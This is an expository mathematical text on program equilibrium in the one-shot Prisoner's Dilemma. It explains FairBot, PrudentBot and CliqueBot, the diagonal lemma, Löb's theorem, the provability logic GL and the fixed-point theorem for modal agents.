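FairBot(Z) and □Z(FairBot) are different strings of symbols, since the first contains the numerals for z and m and the second contains the numeral for the code of a whole sentence. But PA proves that they have the same truth value. □Z(FairBot) is true exactly when PA proves that Z cooperates with FairBot, so FairBot makes the intended move against every opponent. If PA is sound, FairBot is also unexploitable, because it cooperates only when its opponent does.

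The same procedure works for any formula ψ(x, y). Applying the steps above to ψ(x, d(y)) gives an agent X such that PA proves that X(Z) is equivalent to ψ with the code of Z for x and the code of X for y. Taking ψ to be x = y gives CliqueBot, and taking it to be Prov(sub(x, y)) gives FairBot. This is a version of the diagonal lemma, which is usually stated for sentences without an opponent. In that form, for every property that a formula can express, some sentence is provably equivalent to the statement that its own code has that property. *A Survey on Lawvere's Fixed-Point Theorem* observes that the construction does not depend on the property being related to provability. CliqueBot's condition, for example, does not involve provability.

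The lemma establishes only an equivalence, which can hold even when the formula does not refer to itself. For example, PA proves 0 = 0 ↔ □(0 = 0) because it proves both sides, but 0 = 0 does not mention its own code. Luo and Xu refer to work by logicians on how to distinguish real self-reference from such cases. FairBot's formula clearly refers to itself, since it contains the instructions for calculating f.

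PrudentBot, which cooperates exactly when PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it and PA+1 proves that the opponent defects against DefectBot, is only slightly longer. It satisfies

PA ⊢ PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

Only the part before ∧ needs PrudentBot's own code. The part after ∧ uses DefectBot's code, which is the fixed number 1979. From x we calculate sub(x, 1979), which is the code of a sentence, then the code of that sentence's negation, then the code of the conditional "if ¬□⊥, then that negation". We then apply Prov to the code of the conditional.

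### Why there is no infinite regress

FairBot's definition can mention FairBot without being circular because the formula is constructed in a fixed order. One first writes θ(x, y), which does not mention FairBot, then calculates m from the finished text of θ and substitutes m for y. As Luo and Xu remark about the diagonal lemma, the formula exists before anyone substitutes its code, and no step assumes a sentence that does not exist yet.

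The truth of □S depends only on whether some finite list of formulas obeys the rules and ends in S. Nobody has to determine first whether S is true, even when FairBot plays against itself. That case can look like a regress, because FairBot cooperates with itself if there is a proof that it does, which is so if there is a proof that there is a proof, and so on. A proof does not have to contain this whole series, because the equivalence FairBot(FairBot) ↔ □FairBot(FairBot) is a theorem of PA and a proof can use it as a single line. Duclaux and colleagues consider the apparent regress for players with a limit on proof length, where one might expect that no proof could be long enough to contain the series.

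We lose this advantage if we replace proof with truth. Suppose a formula True(s) had the same truth value as S whenever s was the code of a sentence S. We could then use ¬True(sub(x, d(y))) to construct a player that cooperates exactly when its opponent defects. Against itself, this player would cooperate exactly when it defected. This is a version of the liar paradox, and it shows that True cannot exist, which is Tarski's theorem. Following the rule "do whatever the opponent does" against every opponent would also require True, so no agent follows it in general.

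Prov causes no such paradox. Let N be the player that we obtain from ¬Prov(sub(x, d(y))), which cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates with it. When N plays against itself, PA proves N(N) ↔ ¬□N(N). Gödel used this kind of sentence for his first incompleteness theorem, and it has a definite truth value. If PA proved N(N), it would prove □N(N) by D1 and ¬□N(N) by the equivalence, so it would be inconsistent. So if PA is consistent, it does not prove N(N), which makes ¬□N(N) true and therefore N(N) true as well. Two copies of N then cooperate, although PA cannot prove that they do. The *Provability Logic* entry of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that self-reference within the scope of provability does not lead to paradoxes like the liar.

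### Programs that print themselves

Programmers use the same device to write a program that prints its own text without reading it from a file. In the language Python, two lines are enough:

```
s = 's = %r\nprint(s %% s)'
print(s % s)
```

The first line stores a text under the name s. In that text, %r marks a gap, \n marks a line break, and %% becomes a single % sign when the gap is filled. The expression s % s in the second line fills the gap with a quoted copy of the stored text, and the result is the entire program. The program quotes only the text with the gap and includes an instruction for filling it, because a program that quoted itself completely would have to be longer than itself, just as a formula cannot contain the numeral for its own code. The text with the gap corresponds to θ(x, y), its quotation to the numeral for m, and the operation s % s to d.

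Kleene's recursion theorem is the general result about self-reference for programs. It says that for any program that takes two inputs, the second of which is the text of a program, there is another program that takes only the first input and behaves as the original would if given the new program's text as its second input. Applying the theorem to the two-input program "cooperate if the two texts are the same" gives CliqueBot. Barasz and colleagues call the recursion theorem the analogue of the diagonal lemma and use the word "quining" for both.

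Kleene's theorem applies to programs, while the diagonal lemma applies to any formula of arithmetic, including one like Prov that no program can decide. If the two-input program given to Kleene's theorem searches for a proof without limit, the program the theorem produces does too, and it runs forever when there is no proof. With the diagonal lemma, FairBot is a formula that is false of an opponent for which there is no proof.

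### Comparing codes and proving moves

CliqueBot and FairBot both refer to their own codes. CliqueBot only compares its code with the opponent's, while FairBot uses its code only to specify the sentence about how its opponent plays against it. FairBot's move depends on whether PA proves that sentence.

Replacing the self-reference with a fixed number shows what each agent gains by referring to itself. Once we know CliqueBot's code k, we can write the formula x = k. PA proves that this formula makes the same move as CliqueBot against every opponent. But the formula's own code is not k, so CliqueBot defects against it. The formula cooperates with CliqueBot and gets 0, and it defects against a copy of itself.

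FairBot has a similar counterpart, which Barasz and colleagues call JustBot. Its formula is Prov(sub(x, f)), where f is FairBot's code, so it cooperates if PA proves that the opponent cooperates with FairBot. PA proves that JustBot and FairBot make the same move against any given opponent. Yet JustBot can be exploited by the player x = f, which cooperates only with FairBot. PA can prove that this player cooperates with FairBot, so JustBot cooperates with it, but the player defects against JustBot. FairBot is safe here because its cooperation depends on a proof about the opponent's move against FairBot itself.

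The agents also differ in how they respond when someone rewrites the opponent. CliqueBot stops cooperating with a copy of itself if the copy's text changes in any way, whereas proof-based cooperation, as Critch (2016) notes, does not depend on how the opponent is implemented. For FairBot, this follows from the derivability conditions. If PA proves that two opponents Y and Z make the same move against FairBot, written PA ⊢ Y(FairBot) ↔ Z(FairBot), then by D1 and D2 it also proves □Y(FairBot) ↔ □Z(FairBot), so FairBot treats them alike. The formulas x = x and ¬¬(x = x) are one such pair of opponents.

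This tolerance makes FairBot less predictable than CliqueBot. PA can prove what CliqueBot does against every opponent, since comparing two numbers is a calculation. For FairBot, PA proves every case of cooperation but no case of defection. If FairBot cooperates with Z, then PA proves Z(FairBot), so by D1 it proves □Z(FairBot), and hence that FairBot cooperates. If FairBot defects, PA cannot prove it, because that would mean proving that Z(FairBot) is unprovable in PA. PA+1 proves some of the defections, including the one against DefectBot, which is why PrudentBot uses PA+1 to check its opponents.

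In self-play, CliqueBot's move is equivalent to k = k, so it cooperates. For FairBot, the sentence that says it cooperates with itself is equivalent to the statement that PA proves that sentence. This equivalence holds if the sentence is true and provable, or if it is false and unprovable. Leon Henkin asked in 1952 what follows for sentences that are equivalent to their own provability, and Löb found the answer three years later.

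## What happens when two proof-searching formulas meet?

Henkin considered a formula with code q which expresses that the formula with code q is provable, and asked whether it is "provable or independent", where independent means that the theory neither proves nor refutes it. Halbach and Visser point out in *The Henkin Sentence* that he did not ask whether the theory could refute it. He had probably seen that it could not, because refuting the sentence would amount to proving that it has no proof, and PA never proves that about any sentence.

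FairBot's move against a copy of itself is a sentence of this kind, so the outcome depends on whether that sentence is provable. If it is, both copies cooperate and get 2 each. If it is independent, there is no proof, so both defect and get 1 each.

Georg Kreisel replied in 1953 that the answer depends on which formula one uses to express provability. He gave one example in which the sentence is provable and one in which it is refutable. But his formulas were contrived, and Henkin objected in a review that they did not really express provability. *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin* (Löb, 1955) showed that the sentence is provable for the standard formula, which has the form ∃p Proof(p, s).

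### Löb's theorem

Löb's theorem states that if PA proves □S → S, then PA proves S.

If PA is sound, □S → S is true for every sentence S, but by Löb's theorem, PA proves this implication only if it also proves S. When S is ⊥, the implication expresses the consistency of PA, so PA can prove its own consistency only if it is inconsistent. This is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem.

The proof starts by assuming that PA proves □S → S. The diagonal lemma gives a sentence L that PA proves equivalent to □L → S. In words, L is "if this sentence is provable, then S". PA then proves each line below.

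| Line | Theorem of PA | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | L ↔ (□L → S) | the diagonal lemma |
| 2 | □(L → (□L → S)) | D1, applied to one direction of line 1 |
| 3 | □L → □(□L → S) | D2, applied to line 2 |
| 4 | □(□L → S) → (□□L → □S) | D2 |
| 5 | □L → (□□L → □S) | lines 3 and 4 |
| 6 | □L → □□L | D3 |
| 7 | □L → □S | lines 5 and 6 |
| 8 | □L → S | line 7 and the assumption □S → S |
| 9 | L | line 8 is the right-hand side of line 1 |
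| 10 | □L | D1, applied to line 9 |
| 11 | S | lines 8 and 10 |

Lines 1 to 7 hold for any sentence S and show that if L is provable, so is S. The assumption is used only at line 8, where it replaces "S is provable" with S. Line 8 is what L expresses, so PA proves L, and S follows.

At the suggestion of the journal's referee, Löb added that the same reasoning produces a paradox in ordinary language. Let A be any sentence, and let B be "If this sentence is true, then so is A". Suppose B is true. Then its "if" clause holds, and since B is true, A is true too. This shows that if B is true, so is A. That is what B states, so B is true, and therefore A is true. In PA, provability takes the place of truth, and the argument stops at line 7 unless PA proves □S → S. PA does not prove this for most sentences, so the paradox does not arise there.

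The referee also suggested the general theorem; Löb's first draft had dealt only with Henkin's sentence. Halbach and Visser report that Henkin later confirmed to Visser that he had been the referee.

### Two FairBots

Let S be the sentence FairBot(FairBot). PA proves S ↔ □S, and therefore □S → S, so by Löb's theorem PA proves S. This proof shows that FairBot cooperates with itself, so FairBot's condition holds and both copies cooperate.

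Barasz and colleagues credit this result to Vladimir Slepnev, who proved it in an unpublished draft. In the announcement of their paper, they recall that the strategy had appeared in a 2010 post on the forum LessWrong.

The argument so far relies on both moves being the same sentence. Barasz and colleagues call this "a tidy logical accident" and give a second proof that does not need it. Let F₁ be FairBot as constructed earlier, and let F₂ be the formula that the same construction produces from ¬¬Prov(sub(x, d(y))). The double negation does not change what F₂ does, but it gives F₂ a different code. Two CliqueBots that differed only by a double negation would defect against each other. Let A be the sentence F₁(F₂) and B the sentence F₂(F₁).

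1. PA ⊢ □A → B, because F₂ cooperates if PA proves that F₁ does. Likewise PA ⊢ □B → A.
2. PA ⊢ (□A ∧ □B) → (A ∧ B), by combining these two implications.
3. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (□A ∧ □B). By logic, A ∧ B implies A, so D1 and D2 give □(A ∧ B) → □A, and the same holds for B.
4. PA ⊢ □(A ∧ B) → (A ∧ B), by lines 3 and 2.
5. PA ⊢ A ∧ B, by Löb's theorem with A ∧ B as S.

The proof of mutual cooperation uses only half of FairBot's definition, which is that FairBot cooperates if there is a proof that its opponent cooperates. The same proof would work for any two players with this property. The other half, that FairBot cooperates only if there is such a proof, protects it from exploitation.

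### Why they do not both defect

Mutual defection also seems to fit the definitions. If A and B are both false and unprovable, each FairBot finds no proof and defects. Barasz and colleagues explain that the "positive criterion for action" breaks the symmetry between mutual cooperation and mutual defection. FairBot cooperates if a proof exists and defects otherwise, and PA can show that a proof exists much more easily than it can show that none does.

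We can see the difference by trying to copy the argument for defection. It would have to start from □¬A → ¬B, meaning that if PA proves that F₁ defects, then F₂ defects. This is true if PA is consistent, since PA then has no proof of A, and F₂ would need one to cooperate. But PA cannot rule out that it proves both A and ¬A. All it can prove is

(□¬A ∧ ¬□⊥) → ¬B.

The extra condition ¬□⊥ is the statement that PA is consistent. PA cannot prove this, so we cannot drop the condition to get an implication of the form □S → S, and Löb's theorem does not apply.

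If the players search for proofs of defection instead, the outcome is the opposite. Duclaux and colleagues study a program called CupodBot, short for "Cooperate Unless Proof of Defection", which searches for a proof of limited length. Without the limit, it becomes a formula U such that

PA ⊢ ¬U(Z) ↔ □¬Z(U).

When U plays against itself, the sentence ¬U(U) is equivalent to its own provability. By Löb's theorem, PA proves ¬U(U), so both copies defect. Duclaux and colleagues prove, for their own programs, that swapping cooperation and defection throughout both programs also swaps them in the result.

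When U meets FairBot, U cooperates and FairBot defects, so U gets 0 and FairBot gets 3. FairBot would cooperate only if PA proved U(FairBot), which is equivalent to ¬□¬FairBot(U). U would defect only if PA proved ¬FairBot(U), which is equivalent to ¬□U(FairBot). Both sentences state that something has no proof, so PA proves neither. Duclaux and colleagues solved an open problem by obtaining the same result for the limited programs.

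### When FairBot is safe

Suppose FairBot cooperates with some opponent Z. Then □Z(FairBot) is true, which means PA proves Z(FairBot). If PA is sound, Z(FairBot) is true, so Z cooperates with FairBot. No opponent can therefore defect against FairBot while FairBot cooperates, and a player who faces FairBot can get at most 2. Another FairBot already gets 2, so two FairBots are in equilibrium.

Levine states the assumption more narrowly, requiring only that PA prove no false statements about the outputs of the programs in question. But when players are formulas, this is no weaker than assuming soundness, because every sentence of arithmetic is a player. If PA proved a false sentence E, then E, as a player, would defect against everyone, and FairBot would cooperate with it. FairBot is therefore unexploitable if and only if PA is sound.

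The match against DefectBot shows how far FairBot relies on PA. PA refutes DefectBot(FairBot), so by D1 and D2 it proves that □DefectBot(FairBot) is equivalent to □⊥, and hence

PA ⊢ FairBot(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥.

FairBot would cooperate with DefectBot only if PA were inconsistent, so PA+1 proves that it defects and PA does not.

FairBot cooperates with CooperateBot. PA proves CooperateBot(FairBot), so by D1 it proves □CooperateBot(FairBot), and hence FairBot(CooperateBot). Each player gets 2, but FairBot could have gotten 3 by defecting, since CooperateBot cooperates whatever its opponent does.

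### PrudentBot

Barasz and colleagues wanted a player that would defect against CooperateBot for the payoff of 3 and still cooperate with FairBot and with itself. One obvious design defects if PA proves that the opponent will cooperate while it defects, and otherwise behaves like FairBot. A reader suggested this design in the comments on their announcement, and a reply explained why it fails. FairBot cooperates only if PA proves that the new player cooperates. For that, PA would have to prove that the new player's search for a proof that it can exploit FairBot fails, and PA never proves that a proof search fails. So FairBot defects, and the new player defects too.

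PrudentBot instead checks how its opponent treats DefectBot. As we saw, it satisfies

PA ⊢ PrudentBot(Z) ↔ □Z(PrudentBot) ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬Z(DefectBot)).

The part before ∧ is FairBot's condition. The part after it, which we can call the DefectBot test, requires PA+1 to prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. The test is meant to pick out opponents whose cooperation depends on what they face. It was hard to find. According to the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, before two of them wrote a program to work out matches between agents, their best agent failed to cooperate with FairBot.

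PrudentBot is unexploitable for the same reason as FairBot. It cooperates only if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with it, and if PA is sound, the opponent will in fact cooperate. The remaining results have to be worked out one match at a time.

Against DefectBot, PrudentBot defects. PA proves that DefectBot defects against every player, so DefectBot passes the DefectBot test, but □DefectBot(PrudentBot) is equivalent to □⊥. Therefore

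PA ⊢ PrudentBot(DefectBot) ↔ □⊥,

and PA+1 proves that PrudentBot defects.

CooperateBot meets FairBot's condition, so PrudentBot's move depends on the DefectBot test, □(¬□⊥ → ¬CooperateBot(DefectBot)). PA proves CooperateBot(DefectBot), so the conditional inside the box has a conclusion that PA refutes. Such a conditional holds only if its premise ¬□⊥ is false, which makes it equivalent to □⊥. The whole test is then equivalent to □□⊥, and

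PA ⊢ PrudentBot(CooperateBot) ↔ □□⊥.

PA+2 adds the axiom ¬□□⊥ to PA, so it proves that PrudentBot defects. PA+1 does not prove this, because ¬□□⊥ expresses PA+1's own consistency.

Against FairBot, PrudentBot cooperates. We saw that FairBot(DefectBot) is equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves ¬□⊥ → ¬FairBot(DefectBot), and by D1 it proves that FairBot passes the DefectBot test. With the test out of the way, what remains is

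PA ⊢ PrudentBot(FairBot) ↔ □FairBot(PrudentBot),
PA ⊢ FairBot(PrudentBot) ↔ □PrudentBot(FairBot).

These are the equivalences of two FairBots written differently. The five-line proof above applies without change, and PA proves that both players cooperate.

PrudentBot passes its own test when it plays against itself, because PrudentBot(DefectBot) is also equivalent to □⊥. PA therefore proves that PrudentBot(PrudentBot) is equivalent to its own provability, and both copies cooperate by Löb's theorem.

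Duclaux and colleagues mention that a project by Berns in 2026 has put the modal agents of Barasz and colleagues into Lean.

### Why the DefectBot test uses PA+1

FairBot's defection against DefectBot is equivalent to ¬□⊥, the statement that PA has no proof of a falsehood. PA cannot prove this statement, so it cannot prove that FairBot defects against DefectBot. The same is true of PrudentBot, so a version of PrudentBot that made both its searches in PA would defect against its own copy. PA+1 has ¬□⊥ as an axiom and can therefore prove that both agents defect against DefectBot.

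Running both searches in PA+1 would not help, because the player's defection against DefectBot would then depend on the consistency of PA+1, which PA+1 does not prove. The test for defection against DefectBot has to use a stronger theory than the search for the opponent's cooperation.

PrudentBot can test whether its opponent defects against DefectBot in a theory much stronger than PA+1. For example, one possible opponent cooperates exactly when PA+1 proves that the other player cooperates with it. PrudentBot defects against this opponent because PA+1 does not prove that the opponent defects against DefectBot. PA+2 does prove it, and a PrudentBot that ran this test in PA+2 would cooperate. Barasz and colleagues note that using a stronger theory for the test lets PrudentBot cooperate with more opponents without making it easier to exploit. Only the search for a proof that the opponent cooperates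 protects PrudentBot from exploitation, and that search stays in PA.

### Is it right to exploit CooperateBot?

Among these four agents, PrudentBot does better than FairBot only against CooperateBot, where it gets 3 instead of 2. Not everyone will count this as an improvement, since one might think it a merit that FairBot cooperates even with agents that cooperate unconditionally. LaVictoire and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that one might call this cooperation "no great fault".

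Barasz and colleagues answer with an example. You have a cold and must decide whether to go out. Left to yourself, you would stay at home and infect nobody. But the virus has a kind of choice too. It could mutate and make you so ill that you had to go to hospital, where there would be a small chance of a full outbreak, though it is very unlikely to do so. The payoffs make this a Prisoner's Dilemma in which the virus is a CooperateBot. To cooperate, you would have to go out and infect your friends in return for the virus not making you sicker.

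They admit that the example is facetious, but their point is serious. Things in the world are not labeled as agents or non-agents, and with enough imagination almost anything that ignores our decisions can be a CooperateBot in some Prisoner's Dilemma. Barasz and colleagues make the same point in their announcement when they say that a player should not make concessions to rocks that happened not to fall on it.

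Barasz and colleagues also give two variations of the example that would change their answer. If the virus could predict what its host would do and mutate accordingly, one might well negotiate with it. If one cared about the virus as much as about one's friends' health, the payoffs would be different and the game would no longer be a Prisoner's Dilemma. The second variation largely answers the objection from kindness, because the payoffs are supposed to include everything a player cares about. Someone who would feel bad about taking the 3 does not value it at 3.

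A more serious objection is that other players may respond to how a player treats CooperateBot. In the discussion below the announcement by Barasz and colleagues, a reader described a chain of programs that starts with CooperateBot. Each later program simulates its opponent against the previous program in the chain and copies the opponent's move. We can write a similar chain as formulas, with proofs in place of simulations. T₁ cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with CooperateBot, T₂ cooperates if PA proves that its opponent cooperates with T₁, and so on. FairBot cooperates with all of them and gets 2 from each. PrudentBot defects against CooperateBot and gets 3, so T₁ defects against PrudentBot. PrudentBot therefore defects against T₁ as well, and the same happens with every later player in the chain. Against CooperateBot, T₁ and T₂ together, FairBot gets 6 and PrudentBot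 gets 5. One commenter accepted this loss because CooperateBots occur naturally and, in the commenter's view, such chains are probably rarer.

Another reader considered a population whose members meet repeatedly and multiply according to their payoffs. In a population of FairBots, CooperateBots do as well as FairBots, so they can become common by chance. A newly arrived DefectBot then gets 3 from each CooperateBot and 1 from each FairBot, so it does better than FairBot once CooperateBots make up more than half the population. PrudentBots would prevent this, since CooperateBot gets 0 from them. This is a better argument for exploiting CooperateBot than the one about viruses, because it shows a benefit to the cooperators themselves. But the reader pointed out that FairBots can replace PrudentBots, since they do equally well among them, and CooperateBots can then spread again. CliqueBots do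 not have this problem, because they defect against every newcomer.

PrudentBot's advantage therefore depends on which other agents are playing. If each of the four agents plays once against every agent, including a copy of itself, PrudentBot comes first with 8 points. Without CooperateBot, PrudentBot and FairBot would tie with 5 points each. The table gives the move of the agent on the left, the weakest theory in the tower that proves this move, and that agent's payoff.

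| Agent | against CooperateBot | against DefectBot | against FairBot | against PrudentBot | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | cooperates, PA, 2 | cooperates, PA, 0 | cooperates, PA, 2 | cooperates, PA, 0 | 4 |
| DefectBot | defects, PA, 3 | defects, PA, 1 | defects, PA, 1 | defects, PA, 1 | 6 |
| FairBot | cooperates, PA, 2 | defects, PA+1, 1 | cooperates, PA, 2 | cooperates, PA, 2 | 7 |
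| PrudentBot | defects, PA+2, 3 | defects, PA+1, 1 | cooperates, PA, 2 | cooperates, PA, 2 | 8 |

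## When is a player's behaviour fixed by facts about provability alone?

Every result in this table follows from the equivalences that PA proves about the four agents, together with the derivability conditions and Löb's theorem. The calculations never used the agents' Gödel numbers, so we can work out such matches in a simpler language that has a box but no numbers.

### The logic GL

The formulas of this language contain variables p, q, r and so on, the signs ⊥ and ⊤ for a fixed false and a fixed true sentence, the usual logical signs, and □. A variable can stand for any sentence. The logic GL, named after Gödel and Löb, has these axioms:

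- every formula that is true by propositional logic alone, such as □p ∨ ¬□p;
- □(A → B) → (□A → □B), which is D2;
- □(□A → A) → □A, which is Löb's theorem carried out inside PA.

GL also has two rules. The first lets us infer B from A and A → B. The second, which corresponds to D1, lets us infer □A when A is a theorem. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the third axiom first appeared in this modal form in 1963, in a paper on the logical basis of ethics in which Smiley did not consider arithmetic.

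D3 is missing from the list because it follows from the rest. Let B be the formula A ∧ □A.

1. A → (□B → B). Since B implies A, □B implies □A. Given A and □B, we therefore have both A and □A, which is B.
2. □A → □(□B → B), by applying the second rule and D2 to line 1.
3. □(□B → B) → □B, by Löb's axiom.
4. □B → □□A, because B implies □A.
5. □A → □□A, by lines 2, 3 and 4.

GL is sound for PA, meaning that a theorem of GL becomes a theorem of PA when we replace its variables with any sentences of arithmetic and read □ as the provability predicate. This holds because the axioms become facts that PA proves about its own proofs, and the rules preserve provability in PA. Robert Solovay proved the converse in 1976. If GL does not prove a formula, some choice of sentences turns it into a sentence that PA does not prove. GL therefore contains everything that PA can prove in this language about its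 own provability. A program can determine whether GL proves a given formula, but no program can do the same for PA.

### Modal agents and their rank

FairBot's move corresponds to the formula □p, where p stands for the opponent's move against FairBot. PrudentBot's move corresponds to □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q), where p stands for the opponent's move against PrudentBot and q for its move against DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues generalise from these cases. An agent X is a modal agent of rank k if there are modal agents Y₁, …, Yₙ of rank less than k and a fully modalized formula φ such that, for every agent Z,

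PA ⊢ X(Z) ↔ φ(Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ)).

"Fully modalized" means that every variable in φ is inside a box. The opponent Z can be any formula, modal or not. The formula of a rank 0 agent involves no third parties, so p is the only variable it can contain.

| Agent | Formula | Third parties | Lowest rank |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CooperateBot | ⊤ | none | 0 |
| DefectBot | ⊥ | none | 0 |
| FairBot | □p | none | 0 |
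| PrudentBot | □p ∧ □(¬□⊥ → ¬q) | DefectBot | 1 |

The formulas for CooperateBot and DefectBot are fully modalized because they have no variables. The ranks ensure that third parties are simpler than the agent that mentions them. Without this restriction, two agents could each depend on how opponents treat the other, which would make their definitions circular. Arbital's *Modal combat* instead uses "rank" for the largest number of boxes nested inside one another, so FairBot has rank 1 and PrudentBot has rank 2.

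### Why every variable needs a box

Without the box, FairBot's formula would be p, and the player would do whatever its opponent does. No formula does this against every opponent, because such a formula would have to express truth.

With the box, even an opponent that does the opposite of FairBot leads to no contradiction. Let Z be the agent that does the opposite of FairBot's move against Z. PA proves Z(FairBot) ↔ ¬FairBot(Z) and FairBot(Z) ↔ □Z(FairBot), and so

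PA ⊢ Z(FairBot) ↔ ¬□Z(FairBot).

This is Gödel's unprovable sentence again. If PA is consistent, the sentence is true but has no proof in PA, so Z cooperates and FairBot defects, getting 3. If a variable is unboxed, the player's move depends on what the opponent does, and the opponent can be built to do the opposite. Boxing the variable makes the move depend only on what PA proves about the opponent, and PA does not prove every true sentence.

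### One solution for every match

When two modal agents meet, the condition for each agent's move refers to the other's move. Substituting one condition into the other gives an equivalence in which the same sentence appears on both sides, such as S ↔ □□S for two FairBots written differently. We need to know whether such an equivalence always has a solution and whether it can have more than one.

Dick de Jongh and Giovanni Sambin independently answered the first question in 1975 with the fixed-point theorem. Suppose that p occurs in the formula A(p) only inside boxes. Then there is a formula F that does not contain p, and has no variables that A(p) lacks, such that

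GL ⊢ F ↔ A(F).

Such an F is a fixed point of A(p). If every p lies within a single outermost box, we can find F by replacing that box and its contents with ⊤, then substituting the result for p in the original formula. For ¬□p, the first step gives ¬⊤, which is ⊥, and the second gives ¬□⊥. The player N cooperates exactly when PA does not prove that its opponent cooperates with it. N's move against its own copy is therefore a sentence equivalent to its own unprovability, and so to ¬□⊥, the consistency of PA.

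There are also algorithms for formulas with several boxes, but they take more steps. The software package *Craig Interpolation for GL via Coalgebraic Proofs in Lean 4* proves the fixed-point theorem with a construction that Lisa Reidhaar-Olson published around 1990.

The second theorem states that the solution is unique, for sentences of arithmetic as well as for modal formulas. Its proof shows again why the boxes matter. Suppose PA proves both S ↔ A(S) and T ↔ A(T).

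1. If PA proves S ↔ T, then S and T are interchangeable inside boxes. PA can prove this fact about itself. Since p occurs in A(p) only inside boxes, PA ⊢ □(S ↔ T) → (A(S) ↔ A(T)).
2. PA ⊢ □(S ↔ T) → (S ↔ T), because S is equivalent to A(S) and T to A(T).
3. PA ⊢ S ↔ T, by Löb's theorem.

The first line would fail for an unboxed p, since PA cannot generally prove from □(S ↔ T) that S and T have the same truth value.

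For □p, the unique solution is ⊤, which is why FairBot cooperates with its copy. A solution has to make the equivalence p ↔ □p provable in PA. ⊥ is not a solution because PA does not prove ⊥ ↔ □⊥, even though this equivalence is true if PA is consistent.

We can now settle any match between modal agents X and Y. The matches in which X or Y meets the other's third parties involve agents of lower rank, so we may assume that we have already found a modal sentence without variables for each such match. We then substitute Y's condition into X's, which leaves only one unknown, X(Y), which appears only inside boxes. The fixed-point theorem gives a solution without variables, and by uniqueness PA proves that X(Y) is equivalent to it.

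Take the match between N and FairBot. The two conditions are

PA ⊢ N(FairBot) ↔ ¬□FairBot(N),
PA ⊢ FairBot(N) ↔ □N(FairBot).

Substituting the second into the first gives N(FairBot) ↔ ¬□□N(FairBot). The fixed point of ¬□□p is ¬□□⊥, so N cooperates if PA+1 is consistent. Substituting the first into the second gives FairBot(N) ↔ □¬□FairBot(N). The fixed point is □¬□⊤, which is equivalent to □⊥ because ¬□⊤ is refutable. FairBot therefore defects, and N gets 0.

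The result of this calculation depends only on the modal formulas of the two players and their third parties, not on anything else in the players' source code. A mechanical procedure evaluates the variable-free sentences, and for each one, some theory PA+n proves or refutes it. *Cooperative and uncooperative institution designs* (Critch, Dennis and Russell, 2022) describes the program that Barasz and colleagues wrote for this purpose as fast enough to run tournaments between dozens of agents.

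Berns's Lean library ModalAgents (2026), part of a project called *Formalized agent foundations*, also treats the players at this level. Its box has no limit on proof length. Duclaux and colleagues contrast the library with their own work, which tracks proof lengths and includes an evaluator for running the players as programs.

### Opponents that behave alike

The match theorem covers only modal opponents, but a related result covers opponents defined by any formula. Barasz and colleagues call two agents Y and Z behaviourally equivalent if, for every agent W, PA proves Y(W) ↔ Z(W). A modal agent X always takes the same action against two behaviourally equivalent opponents.

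To see why, let φ be X's formula and Y₁, …, Yₙ its third parties. φ determines X's move against Y from the sentences Y(X), Y(Y₁), …, Y(Yₙ), and X's move against Z from Z(X), Z(Y₁), …, Z(Yₙ). PA proves that each sentence in the first list is equivalent to its counterpart in the second. By D1 and D2, replacing a sentence inside a box with a provably equivalent one doesn't change the truth value of the whole formula. PA therefore proves that φ has the same truth value for both lists, and hence that X(Y) ↔ X(Z).

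CliqueBot's behaviour is not fixed by facts about provability alone, so it is not a modal agent. It cooperates with a copy of itself but defects against the behaviourally equivalent formula x = k, where k is CliqueBot's code. The player "x is even" is not a modal agent either, because it cooperates with x = x but defects against ¬¬(x = x).

Some players that treat equivalent opponents alike are still not modal. Let PA+ω be the theory that combines the axioms of all the theories PA+n. The sentence "PA+ω is consistent" has no free variable, so as a player it makes the same move against everyone. Barasz and colleagues give it as an example of a sentence that no PA+n can decide. Some PA+n decides any modal player's match against CooperateBot, so this player is not modal.

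### Why PrudentBot needs a third party

PrudentBot's definition is less elegant than FairBot's because it refers to DefectBot. Barasz and colleagues proved that no agent of rank 0 can do as well as PrudentBot. They showed that if X has rank 0 and PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, then PA also proves that X cooperates with CooperateBot.

Let φ(p) be X's formula.

1. PA ⊢ X(CooperateBot) ↔ φ(⊤), since PA proves that CooperateBot cooperates with X.
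2. PA ⊢ X(FairBot) ↔ φ(□X(FairBot)), since FairBot's move against X is equivalent to □X(FairBot).
3. PA ⊢ □X(FairBot), by D1 and the assumption that PA proves X(FairBot).
4. PA ⊢ X(FairBot) ↔ φ(⊤), because line 3 allows us to replace □X(FairBot) with ⊤ in line 2.
5. PA ⊢ X(CooperateBot), by lines 1 and 4 and the assumption.

If PA proves that X cooperates with FairBot, it also proves that FairBot cooperates with X, just as CooperateBot does. The decision of a rank 0 agent depends only on what is provable about its opponent's action against it, so if X has rank 0, it acts the same way against both. Assuming that PA proves X(FairBot) excludes no case of mutual cooperation, because FairBot cooperates only when there is such a proof.

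### Several definitions of FairBot

Duclaux and colleagues discuss a player called CIMCIC, which looks for a proof of the conditional "if I cooperate, my opponent cooperates". If we drop the limit on proof length and write A for the player's move and B for the opponent's, its definition is A ↔ □(A → B). This seems easier to satisfy than FairBot's condition, since the proof may assume the player's own cooperation. But the two players are the same:

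1. □B → A. If B is provable, then so is A → B, which is the condition for A.
2. A → □A. The sentence A is equivalent to □(A → B), which by D3 implies □□(A → B). Inside the outer box we can replace □(A → B) with A.
3. A → □B. Given A, we have □(A → B) by definition and □A by line 2, and D2 then gives □B.
4. A ↔ □B, by lines 1 and 3.

A definition of this kind mentions the player's own move, which the definition of a modal agent does not allow. Barasz and colleagues show that the fixed-point theorem can always eliminate the player's own move from its formula, so this makes no difference. Here the two-step method turns □(p → q) into □(⊤ → q), which is equivalent to □q.

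We need Löb's theorem to show the converse, that FairBot satisfies CIMCIC's definition, although the derivation did not use it. With □B in place of A, that definition becomes □B ↔ □(□B → B), and the implication from right to left is Löb's axiom.

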